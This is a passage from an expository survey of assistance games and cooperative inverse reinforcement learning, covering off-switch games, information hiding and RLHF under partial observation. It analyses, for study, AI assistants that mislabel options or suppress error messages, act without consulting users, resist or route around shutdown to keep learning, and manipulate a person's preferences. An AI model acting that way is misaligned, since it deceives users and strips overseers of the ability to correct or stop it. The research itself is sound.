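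They could also earn 10.5 with an honest display if she ignored the brand and picked the first machine when she prefers GPUs and the second when she prefers CPUs. Like fetching the strainer to ask for tea, this requires them to agree on what the signal means. Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that people would do this. They prove that in every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the assistant interferes or the human gives up immediate reward to send a signal. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't change that, because she is the one with information to share. If both can send messages, she can say which type she wants and then pick her favourite brand, earning them 11.

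Mislabelling machines is closer to ordinary deception than filtering the list is, because a user who believes the display will think she has reserved a machine with GPUs. Mislabelling is also a best response to her behaviour, so an engineer who solves an assistance POMDP with a literal human could produce this policy without intending to.

### A human who makes mistakes

The third incentive can arise even when neither player has private information. Suppose a person has to run a command with one of two flags (optional settings). One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives both values, or a short summary, which identifies the better flag but gives no values. From the summary, she knows that the better flag is worth 4 on average.

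A perfectly rational human would earn 4 on average with either document. Emmons and colleagues instead assume a Boltzmann-rational human, with a parameter β that multiplies each flag's expected value inside the exponential. A higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the results are:

| What she learns | Chance of picking the better flag | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Manual: the better flag is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
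| Manual: the better flag is worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Summary: the better flag is worth 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The manual is therefore worth (6.994 + 0.731)/2 = 3.862, which is 0.066 less than the summary. The best assistant shows her the summary, although it is less informative.

The calculation doesn't include any misreading, although the paper's informal explanation is that a long manual is easier to misread. The human understands both documents perfectly, and her mistakes depend only on how much she thinks is at stake. When she learns that the better flag is worth only 1, she picks the worse one 27% of the time. The summary helps because it keeps her from finding out that the choice hardly matters. When β is below about 0.77, the manual is better. This incentive therefore depends heavily on the Boltzmann model accurately describing human error. More communication won't remove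 it, because neither player has anything private to communicate.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has a drawback. The human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for each product. The assistant sees the second number for some or all of the products, and it can hide products from her. She then picks from the remaining products, with a Boltzmann preference for higher first numbers. If the assistant hides $k$ products, it should hide those with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it can't see as 0.5.

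The simplest case, in which she always picks the highest number she sees and the assistant sees all five of its own numbers, has an exact solution. If $m$ products stay visible, the average value of her choice is

$$\frac{m}{m+1} + \left(1 - \frac{m+1}{12}\right).$$

The first term is the average of the highest of $m$ random numbers, and the second is the average of the top $m$ out of five. The total is 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing and 1.42 if it hides two or three products. If it hides four, the total falls back to 1.33, because the assistant has made the choice for her and her own information goes unused. If they could pool their numbers, they would average 1.48. Hiding two or three products therefore recovers more than half of what they lose by not being able to talk.

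The simulations, which ran 30,000 games for each setting, showed a similar trade-off. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the reward. When the assistant could see more of its own numbers, it was worth hiding more products, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which left her no choice. The simulated humans were all programs that followed the Boltzmann rule, and the paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

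### The off-switch game

Private information also affects whether an AI system would let people switch it off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the four researchers who introduced CIRL, argues that a system uncertain about what people want also has a reason to let them switch it off.

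In this game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let her decide. If she is perfectly rational, she lets the action go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, and

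$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the most reward the robot can get without her. The inequality is strict whenever the action could be either good or bad, so a robot that is unsure does best to wait.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting straight away is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

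$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-10) = 6 - 10e,$$

which is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. In general, if the action is good with probability $p$, waiting beats acting only when $e < 1 - p$. The robot should defer only if she is less likely to be wrong than it would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time, and this assumes that its 99% is justified.

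Later work made this structure more formal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it as a game of incomplete information in which Nature draws $U$ and only the human learns it. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also models human error with a fixed probability that the human acts rationally.

### The off-switch game with private information

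The human in the original off-switch game knows everything the robot knows, as in any CIRL game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. Each player receives a private observation about the state. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits for the human, and both receive a payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. The human is perfectly rational, and consulting her takes no time or effort.

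In one of their examples, the File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and it knows whether the code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

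| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she says yes. Her answers are right if the code is modern but wrong if it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0. Always asking is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

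The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. If the two could pool their information, they would earn 2. The analysis of the original game concluded that an uncertain assistant should defer to a rational human. Here the assistant is uncertain and the human is rational, but the optimal assistant still acts without asking her half of the time.

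However, the game treats acting without asking and disabling an off switch as the same action, as the original game did. Few people would describe running a harmless script without permission as resisting shutdown, so the File Deletion Game is a better model of when an assistant should consult its user than of when it would resist shutdown. Garber and colleagues argue that a policy that maximises the human's payoff may still be worrying, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. For example, if each unapproved run does more than 1.5 points of damage that the table doesn't count, she would be better off if the assistant always asked.

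The original conclusion holds when the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's. There is then an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always defers, even if the human doesn't know the full state. If the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never defers.

Giving the human more information can make an optimal assistant defer less. In a variant of the game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, type A code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B code is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human can only tell 1.x from 2.0, the assistant always asks, she agrees only on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full version number, she also agrees on 1.1. This helps with type B code, which is worth +3 there, but she would agree to type A code on 1.1, where it is worth −2, and refuse it on 1.0,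 where it is worth +1. The optimal assistant therefore runs type A code without asking, which raises the average payoff to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which an assistant defers less after losing information.

### Limited communication

If the assistant could tell the human everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to her without any loss. Garber and colleagues claim that a little communication can nevertheless lead to less deference than none. In their example, the assistant observes A1, A2 or A3, and the human observes B1, B2, B3 or B4, each with probability 1/4. A1 and A2 each have probability $p$, which can be very small. The table gives the payoff for acting in each case, multiplied by the probability of the assistant's observation:

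| Human observes | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the assistant does best by always waiting for the human's approval. She approves only when she observes B4, which gives an average payoff of 30/4. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it can tell her whether it has observed A1 or A2, and act alone after A3. This raises the average payoff to (15 + 15 + 9)/4 = 39/4. The assistant now hardly ever defers to her, since it does so with probability only $2p$.

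The paper presents this as the only optimal policy (apart from swapping the messages), but its list of alternatives omits one. The assistant can send one message for both A1 and A3 and the other for A2, and always wait. She then approves B1 and B4 after the first message and B2 and B4 after the second, which is worth (24 + 15)/4 = 39/4, the same as the paper's policy. The example as printed therefore shows that deferring less can be as good as always deferring, but not that it can be better. Changing the 1 in the table to 1.5 fixes this. Always waiting is still the only best policy without messages, but with two messages, acting alone after A3 earns 39.5/4 while always waiting earns at most 39/4. With a third message, the assistant could describe its observation fully, and always waiting would again be optimal.

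Garber and colleagues also considered a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask her, which may be more realistic. Extra information still has odd effects on deference in this case. Giving the human more information can even lower the payoff, so an assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like these arise in practice. Their games last only one round, so the results don't cover an assistant that learns from earlier refusals.

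One response is to stop relying on uncertainty about preferences to make an assistant defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the one-round game of Garber and colleagues and gives the assistant a small set of separate utilities, which it claims guarantee that the assistant accepts correction and shutdown. One of them penalises actions that would change the assistant's ability to pursue a broad range of other objectives. This approach gives up some task reward for deference. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always asked would earn 1 instead of 1.75. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also models oversight as a game between a human and an AI system, without requiring the system to be uncertain about the human's preferences or learn her reward function.

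### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Private information causes a different problem when people train an assistant by rating its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of what a system has done, a reward function is inferred from their choices, and the system is trained to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when the person sees only part of what the system did. She forms a belief about the rest and judges each example by how good she expects it to be. Standard RLHF infers the reward as if she saw everything, so it trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

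Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ how good it looks to her on average. The difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi),$$

where $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount by which she overestimates the policy's results and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Suppose the trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is in fact worse. The left-hand side is then larger for the trained policy, so she must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real reward to make a better impression. Their theorem says that at least one of the two must occur in this situation, provided that each state always produces the same observation.

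In an example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the user sees no message, she may think the assistant didn't attempt the installation, when it tried and failed. If she isn't suspicious enough, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In an example of overjustification, the assistant produces a long log because the user might otherwise doubt that it had done the work, even though she would rather not read the log.

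An assistant that solves an assistance game can have the opposite incentive to the RLHF system, because it is rewarded for the quality of the human's decisions rather than for her opinion of its work. Emmons and colleagues describe an installation that succeeds half of the time on a machine with logging turned off. Afterwards, the human can run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she does best not to run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on.

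A possible remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the program that interprets her feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, and it led to the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth because two different reward functions would have produced exactly the same feedback, so more data would not have helped. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback there was also ambiguous. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes after every possible observation.

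In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to make that requirement more realistic. People don't keep a probability for every possible sequence of events, so the paper represents a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks certain features are present. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A program that knew they believed the hand was holding the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what she observes are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate these beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't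 test this.

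## The view that the assumptions common to these models fail

Lang and Forré's method works only if somebody can say what the evaluator believes. Every model of assistance described so far similarly requires a rule connecting what a person wants with what she does. Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a rule reliably, and some also doubt that a person has a fixed reward for the rule to apply to.

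### Rewards and mistakes

What a person does depends on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. An online post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, writes this as

$$p(R) = \pi,$$

where $R$ is her reward, $\pi$ is the policy an observer sees, and $p$ is a planner, a map from rewards to policies that includes her biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't work out $R$ from $\pi$ alone.

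To see why, take any planner $p$ and reward $R$ that together fit what she does. Define another planner $p'$ that treats every reward the way $p$ treats its negative, so $p'(R) = p(-R)$. Then $p'(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, and the pair $(p',-R)$ fits just as well. Someone who always fetches the cup in the tea-and-coffee game may value it more than the strainer and pick the better object, or value it less and pick the worse one. She may also fetch it out of habit, in which case any reward fits. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all of these explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation. This is worse than not knowing the scale of her reward, because an assistant that settles on $-R$ does the opposite of what she wants.

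Hardly anyone systematically does what she likes least, so the assistant can start with a prior over planners as well as over rewards. Suppose it considers $R$ and $-R$ equally likely, and gives probability 0.99 to the human pursuing what she wants and 0.01 to her doing the reverse. Once it has seen her behave as $R$ predicts, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of $R$, which is good enough for most purposes. But further observations won't improve those odds, because her behaviour fits equally well whether she wants $R$ and pursues it or wants $-R$ and does the reverse.

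A prior over human models can decide between explanations of a person's behaviour when it draws on something its designer knows about people. Data can then refine the prior wherever two explanations predict different behaviour. Forgetfulness, for instance, affects behaviour more in long tasks than in short ones. But data can't check the part of the prior that separates explanations with identical predictions.

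The prior also has to include something close to the truth. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that outside very narrow domains no model of how preferences produce behaviour will be completely accurate, since a full account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Psychology and machine learning can improve the models, but some error will remain. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

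In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study three standard models of human behavior. They examine when an observer who assumes the wrong model still infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, the same ranking of all policies. The assumption that people act optimally is highly sensitive to error, Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate error, and the maximum-entropy model falls in between. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the world responds to actions. More data would not fix these failures, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data.

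Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse an inferred preference. A Boltzmann-rational person can have a biscuit now, worth 1, or a cake two steps later, worth 3. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the cake is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to her when she chooses, and she picks the biscuit slightly more often. An observer who knows that the biscuit is worth 1 can recover the 0.75 from how often she picks each. But if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it concludes that the cake is worth 0.75/0.81, or about 0.93, when received immediately. If it could hand her either one immediately, it would choose the biscuit, although she would prefer the cake.

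These problems affect every model in which the assistant infers θ from behaviour, but not a Dec-POMDP for two robots that both know the reward. In an assistance POMDP, the designer supplies the human's policy for each θ, including her mistakes. A CIRL game assumes a particular planner, usually a perfectly rational one, and a partially observable assistance game needs the same kind of assumption. The problems also vary in severity. AssistanceZero helped real people after training with a rough model of how they build houses, though people's mistakes in placing blocks are fairly easy to recognise.

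### When the true reward has probability zero

In the off-switch game, a robot lets the human decide whether to switch it off because her decision is evidence about her reward. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyzed the case where the robot's beliefs rule out her actual reward.

In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. She recommends actions, and the assistant decides whether to take them. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her. The designers give the assistant this formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error turns it into 2 + 52θ. The assistant doesn't know that such an error is possible.

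| Outcome | Value to the human | Value according to the faulty assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action, θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty assistant prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so no recommendation from the human can change its choice. Every belief it could hold gives the true value of −50 probability zero. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and θ = 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The average is therefore at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty assistant values shutting down at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more.

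A little doubt would have made a large difference. Suppose the faulty assistant had given a probability of 1% to the correct formula, and so 0.5% to a value of −50. Suppose it also believes that she gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time. After a single order to shut down, its probability for −50 is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.995}{0.005 \times 0.995 + 0.995 \times 0.005} = 0.5.$$

It now expects the risky action to lose about 11 points, so it shuts down. If its prior had been exactly zero, no number of orders would have made it shut down.

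Carey considered several repairs. If the designers hard-code the assistant to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and then shut down any assistant that ignores her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the assistant can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the off switch, the faulty version takes that route, because it expects her to press the switch by mistake occasionally. A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly built assistants shut down too. Another scheme, called utility indifference, makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the assistant would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version, this works if the route around the switch has a small penalty and fails if it brings a small benefit.

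Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an assistant should obey for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same label. It perfectly predicts that the human will order "the action", passes the test, and takes the bad action from then on.

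Carey accepts that some part of any design has to work, but objects to how much has to work in this one. An off switch is meant for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, and here it depends on an entire prior and reward function being free of serious errors. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

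None of this is unique to CIRL. Carey's games are a variant of a POMDP in which the human only recommends actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether the CIRL assistant's freedom to disregard people is a feature or a bug. According to *Human Control* (2023), a CIRL system may ignore instructions because the human makes mistakes or because its prior is inaccurate. Ignoring an order can help the human if she is mistaken but harm her if the prior is wrong, and an assistant with a bad prior will often take its own error for hers. An accurate prior doesn't guarantee deference either, since Garber and colleagues found that private information can make it best to act without asking.

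### An assistant that has finished learning

The off-switch argument also weakens as the assistant learns, because the assistant then gains less from asking. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this point into an objection to relying on uncertainty for obedience at all. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the Arbital article as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

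In Arbital's example, an AI believes that one of three utility functions is right, each with probability 1/3. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is right and would do fairly well at pursuing it. It begins to optimise for the first function, then notices its programmers approaching the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

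Suppose the best compromise between the remaining two functions would score 40 under either, while people left to themselves would score 60 under the right one. The AI then prefers to be switched off. But if it could also avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then score 90, it would prefer to resist. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but it can do that without letting them stop it.

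The scheme still fails if the AI is made to believe that it can't learn any more. The AI had a reason to defer only because people's behaviour depends on which function is right, and that dependence lets it learn by watching them. If it can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it will maximise the average of the remaining functions, which is a fixed objective like any other.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an assistant doesn't need to defer if it is certain about what people want and correct. People want an off switch to protect them from the assistant's errors, and by assumption this assistant makes none about what they want. Arbital concedes a similar point, that designers could let an AI improve itself at any speed if its prior reliably led to the right values.

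CIRL also offers a reason for the assistant not to resist shutdown first and learn later. A rational human who knows how the assistant works would consider that option before pressing the off switch. If she still presses it, she must expect shutdown to be better than letting the assistant keep learning. An assistant with a correct model of her should therefore comply, however good it is at learning.

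Both replies fail when the prior or the model of the human is wrong. The assistant may become certain of the wrong reward. The human may press the switch because she thinks the assistant's whole way of interpreting evidence is flawed, but none of its hypotheses corresponds to that reason. It will treat the press as more evidence about which of its candidate rewards is right, or as a mistake on her part. This is a real possibility, because when two explanations of her behaviour make the same predictions, the assistant's choice between them depends only on its prior.

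So the objection about finished learning depends on the same kind of error as Carey's, but it adds that a capable assistant that can foresee becoming certain has a reason to resist now, while it is still unsure. This applies to any assistant that updates a fixed prior by Bayes' rule, whether the designer treats the human as a player or as part of the environment, and whether or not either side has private information. Uncertainty can still be useful while the assistant has a lot to learn from people and cannot easily bypass them.

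### People who are still learning what they want

The human in a CIRL game sees θ before her first move. But many people find out what they like by trying things, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. In each round, the human asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and she sees the payout. The robot sees only her requests. Both want to maximize the total payout.

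The robot can help by making her try machines that she would have neglected, and by making her choices more consistent once the best machine is clear. It can also do harm. A simple robot that always plays the machine she has requested most often works well if she already knows what she wants and makes occasional errors. But if she is still learning and always asks for the machine that has paid best so far, the two can get stuck on a bad machine permanently. She keeps asking for it because it is the only one she sees, so the robot keeps playing it.

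A person who learns well on her own isn't necessarily the easiest to help. Suppose each machine pays either 1 or 0, and she uses a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. If the last machine paid 1, she asks for it again, and if it paid 0, she asks for another at random. On her own she does poorly, because she leaves the best machine every time it fails to pay. But the robot can work out each payout from her next request, so it has all the information it needs to follow the best possible strategy.

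The experiments used four machines and 50 rounds, and measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always playing the best machine. A win-stay-lose-shift player helped by a trained robot had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best strategy had without a robot. Across twelve kinds of simulated player, players whose early requests carried more information about the best machine tended to have lower regret with a robot's help (correlation −0.82).

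These gains depend on the robot knowing how she learns. A robot with the right model added 3.75 points to the win-stay-lose-shift player's total, but one that assumed she already knew the best machine lowered it by 1.97. For a player who usually picks the machine with the best record so far, the right model added 2.13 points and the wrong one lost 3.95. The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also shrinks when her requests take effect directly, because she then has to play a machine to send a signal. All the players were programs following simple rules, so the experiments don't show which rule real people are closest to.

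This objection applies mainly to the definition of CIRL. A Dec-POMDP can include a θ that neither player sees and rewards that only the human sees. Once a designer has chosen a model of how the human learns, the robot faces a POMDP whose hidden state contains θ and the human's state of mind. The difficulty is then finding the right model of her learning.

### Wants that change

Even a person who knows what she wants today may want something else next month, and the assistant may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies both possibilities. A CIRL game rules them out because θ is drawn once at the start and never changes.

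Suppose the right drink in the tea-and-coffee game is worth 6 to a coffee drinker and 4 to a tea drinker. Before the game starts, the assistant can give a sales pitch that turns tea drinkers into coffee drinkers. If the reward depends on what the human wants when she drinks, the pitch raises the value of serving a tea drinker from 4 to 6, so the best assistant gives it. If the reward depends on what she originally wanted, the assistant has no reason to give the pitch, but it would also have to keep serving tea to someone who had come to prefer coffee on her own.

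A modeller could try to keep θ fixed by making it conditional, as in "she wants tea unless she hears the pitch, and coffee if she does". Then the assistant never changes θ and only acts on what it learns about θ. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* finds this unsatisfactory. The human doesn't know any such conditional reward, and the assistant still chooses in practice which half of it will apply. Her behaviour also can't show the relative scale of the two halves, because rescaling either one leaves her best actions unchanged. Whether the assistant gives the pitch may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale in its prior.

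The designer could set the scales so that the assistant gains nothing from either outcome. This requires recognising which rewards result from manipulation, and a preference for simple explanations may give the wrong answer. The post gives the example of a person forcibly injected with heroin. A model of her as an opioid maximiser would be much simpler than a model of an actual human.

A commenter on the post thought these were minor failings, since no AI could be expected to work out what an irrational person wants if she can't do so herself. This defence is fair when the person is confused, but less convincing when the assistant manipulates her, because she had a clear preference until the assistant changed it.

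POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs can represent a changing θ by making it part of the hidden state that the assistant's actions affect. They still need a reward function that specifies whether the human's earlier or later preferences count, and solving the model can't settle that choice because it is one of the inputs.

### Goals that nobody can list in advance

Before an assistant can hold a belief about θ, the designer has to specify the values θ could take. That is easy for two drinks, and it was possible for the houses in the Minecraft game because every house is a way of filling the same grid. There is no such grid for the goals of a person planning a cake. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and later adds that it must contain no dairy.

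Ma and colleagues' open-universe assistance game replaces θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language. Both the number and content of the goals can change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Ma and colleagues don't try to solve this game exactly. Their method, GOOD, uses language models to propose sets of goals from the conversation, remove those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. In one version, a language model compares the sets two at a time, and the method keeps those that win often and consistently. Another language model then chooses an action or a question.

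A test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, the pairwise method ranked one of them first every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate or for probabilities gave the right answer 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right 33% of the time, no better than the 37% for a model that simply answered the question. The method chooses very well from a list that contains the answer, but producing such a list remains difficult, which was the original objection.

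Ma and colleagues also tested the whole method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming tasks, with language models playing the users. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used the full conversation or a summary of it, at slightly higher running costs. Testing several configurations gave the method more chances to win, and most of the judges were also language models. In a small check, their comparisons of the methods agreed closely with those of human raters (correlations of 0.99 for part of the shopping domain and 0.85 for part of the robot domain).

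CIRL games, assistance POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs all require the designer to specify the possible goals. Letting the set of goals grow also brings back the problem of influence. An assistant rewarded for the number of satisfied goals could increase its reward by persuading the user to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy.

### Helping without inferring a reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids many of these difficulties by leaving θ out. The assistant instead tries to increase the human's empowerment, meaning how much her actions influence what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between her present action $a^H$ and a future state $s^+$, given the present state $s$:

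$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = E\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

Suppose a person is equally likely to try the left or the right door. If the doors open onto different rooms, her choice determines where she ends up, so the mutual information between her choice and her final location is 1 bit. If obstacles block both doors, she stays where she is whichever door she tries, and the mutual information is 0. An assistant that clears the obstacles raises it from 0 to 1 bit without knowing which room she prefers. The actual method trains a neural network to estimate this quantity and uses the estimate as the assistant's reward, so that the assistant also prepares for influence she will have later.

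A theorem connects empowerment with reward. Over a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of her empowerment, β says how reliably she picks better actions, $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm, and $J$ is her average reward. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable, and that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. $J$ is an average over all those possible rewards, so the theorem promises nothing about the reward of a particular person.

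In experiments with Overcooked, a video game about working together in a kitchen, the assistants earned these average scores when paired with a program trained to imitate human players:

| Kitchen layout | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
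| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred a reward did no better than random actions in one kitchen and much worse in another, so it was a weak baseline. The results don't show that empowerment would beat a well-trained solution to an assistance POMDP, and the experiments involved no real people.

The method also can no longer favour the outcome she wants. In the tea-and-coffee game, suppose she fetches the strainer when she wants tea and the cup when she wants coffee. One assistant brews tea when it sees the strainer and coffee when it sees the cup, and another does the reverse. Her choice of object determines the drink in both cases, so both assistants give her the same empowerment, but she and the first assistant earn 5.4, while she and the second earn 1.4. If she always fetches the cup, the mutual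 information is zero whatever the assistant brews, so the measure gives the assistant no guidance.

An assistant that maximises empowerment may work against the human when her goal means giving up options. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices about where to go on holiday. The method doesn't need a prior over rewards or a list of goals, but it assumes that both sides see the same state and that the assistant can see the human's actions, so it doesn't cover the private information that a general Dec-POMDP allows.

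## Whether people and assistants settle on the same convention

An assistant can misread a person who is trying to tell it something, even if it has the right list of goals and a sound model of her mistakes. The CIRL game gives a better result than a model with a fixed human only if the person and the assistant interpret her actions the same way. In the tea-and-coffee game, the strainer can signal tea or coffee, and either rule works if both players follow it. A convention is a shared rule like this, where another rule would also have worked.

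### What a mismatch costs

A literal assistant assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. A pragmatic assistant assumes that she also chooses her actions to inform it. Suppose the teaching human fetches the strainer when she wants tea and the cup when she wants coffee, and the pragmatic assistant brews accordingly. The literal assistant brews tea when it sees a cup, because tea is more likely. A perfectly literal human never fetches the strainer, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the literal assistant should believe if it sees one. The table is based on the assumption that it brews tea, as it would if it thought a Boltzmann-rational person had fetched the strainer by mistake.

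| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Teaching human | 3.8 | 5.4 |

A literal human paired with a pragmatic assistant always fetches the cup and always gets coffee, which is worth 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6. A teaching human paired with a literal assistant always gets tea, which is worth 0.6 × (1 + 4) + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. Both mismatched pairs do worse than two players who don't try to communicate.

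Both matched pairs are equilibria. The literal pair has a value of 4.4, which falls to 3.8 if only the human starts teaching and to 3.6 if only the assistant starts expecting teaching. This depends on what the literal assistant is assumed to do when it sees a strainer. If it brewed coffee, a coffee drinker could fetch a strainer and get a reward of 4 instead of 2, so the literal pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

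Neither player has to be certain about the other before switching. If a share $q$ of people teach, the pragmatic assistant earns 3.6 + 1.8$q$ on average and the literal one earns 4.4 − 0.6$q$, so the pragmatic assistant is better once more than a third of people teach. By the same calculation, teaching is worthwhile for the human if she thinks there is more than a one in four chance that her assistant is pragmatic. The better choice of assistant therefore depends on how many people teach, and on whether more of them start teaching as they get used to an assistant.

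### Simulated cooks and a small pilot study

The sandwich-and-soup version of Malik and colleagues' cooking game shows why a literal human and an assistant that used ordinary IRL failed so often. A literal human who wants soup picks at random among bread, meat and tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich picks at random between bread and meat. If the recipes are equally likely and she prepares bread, the assistant's probability that she wants a sandwich rises only to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. If she wants soup, she reveals it only when she picks tomatoes, which happens a third of the time.

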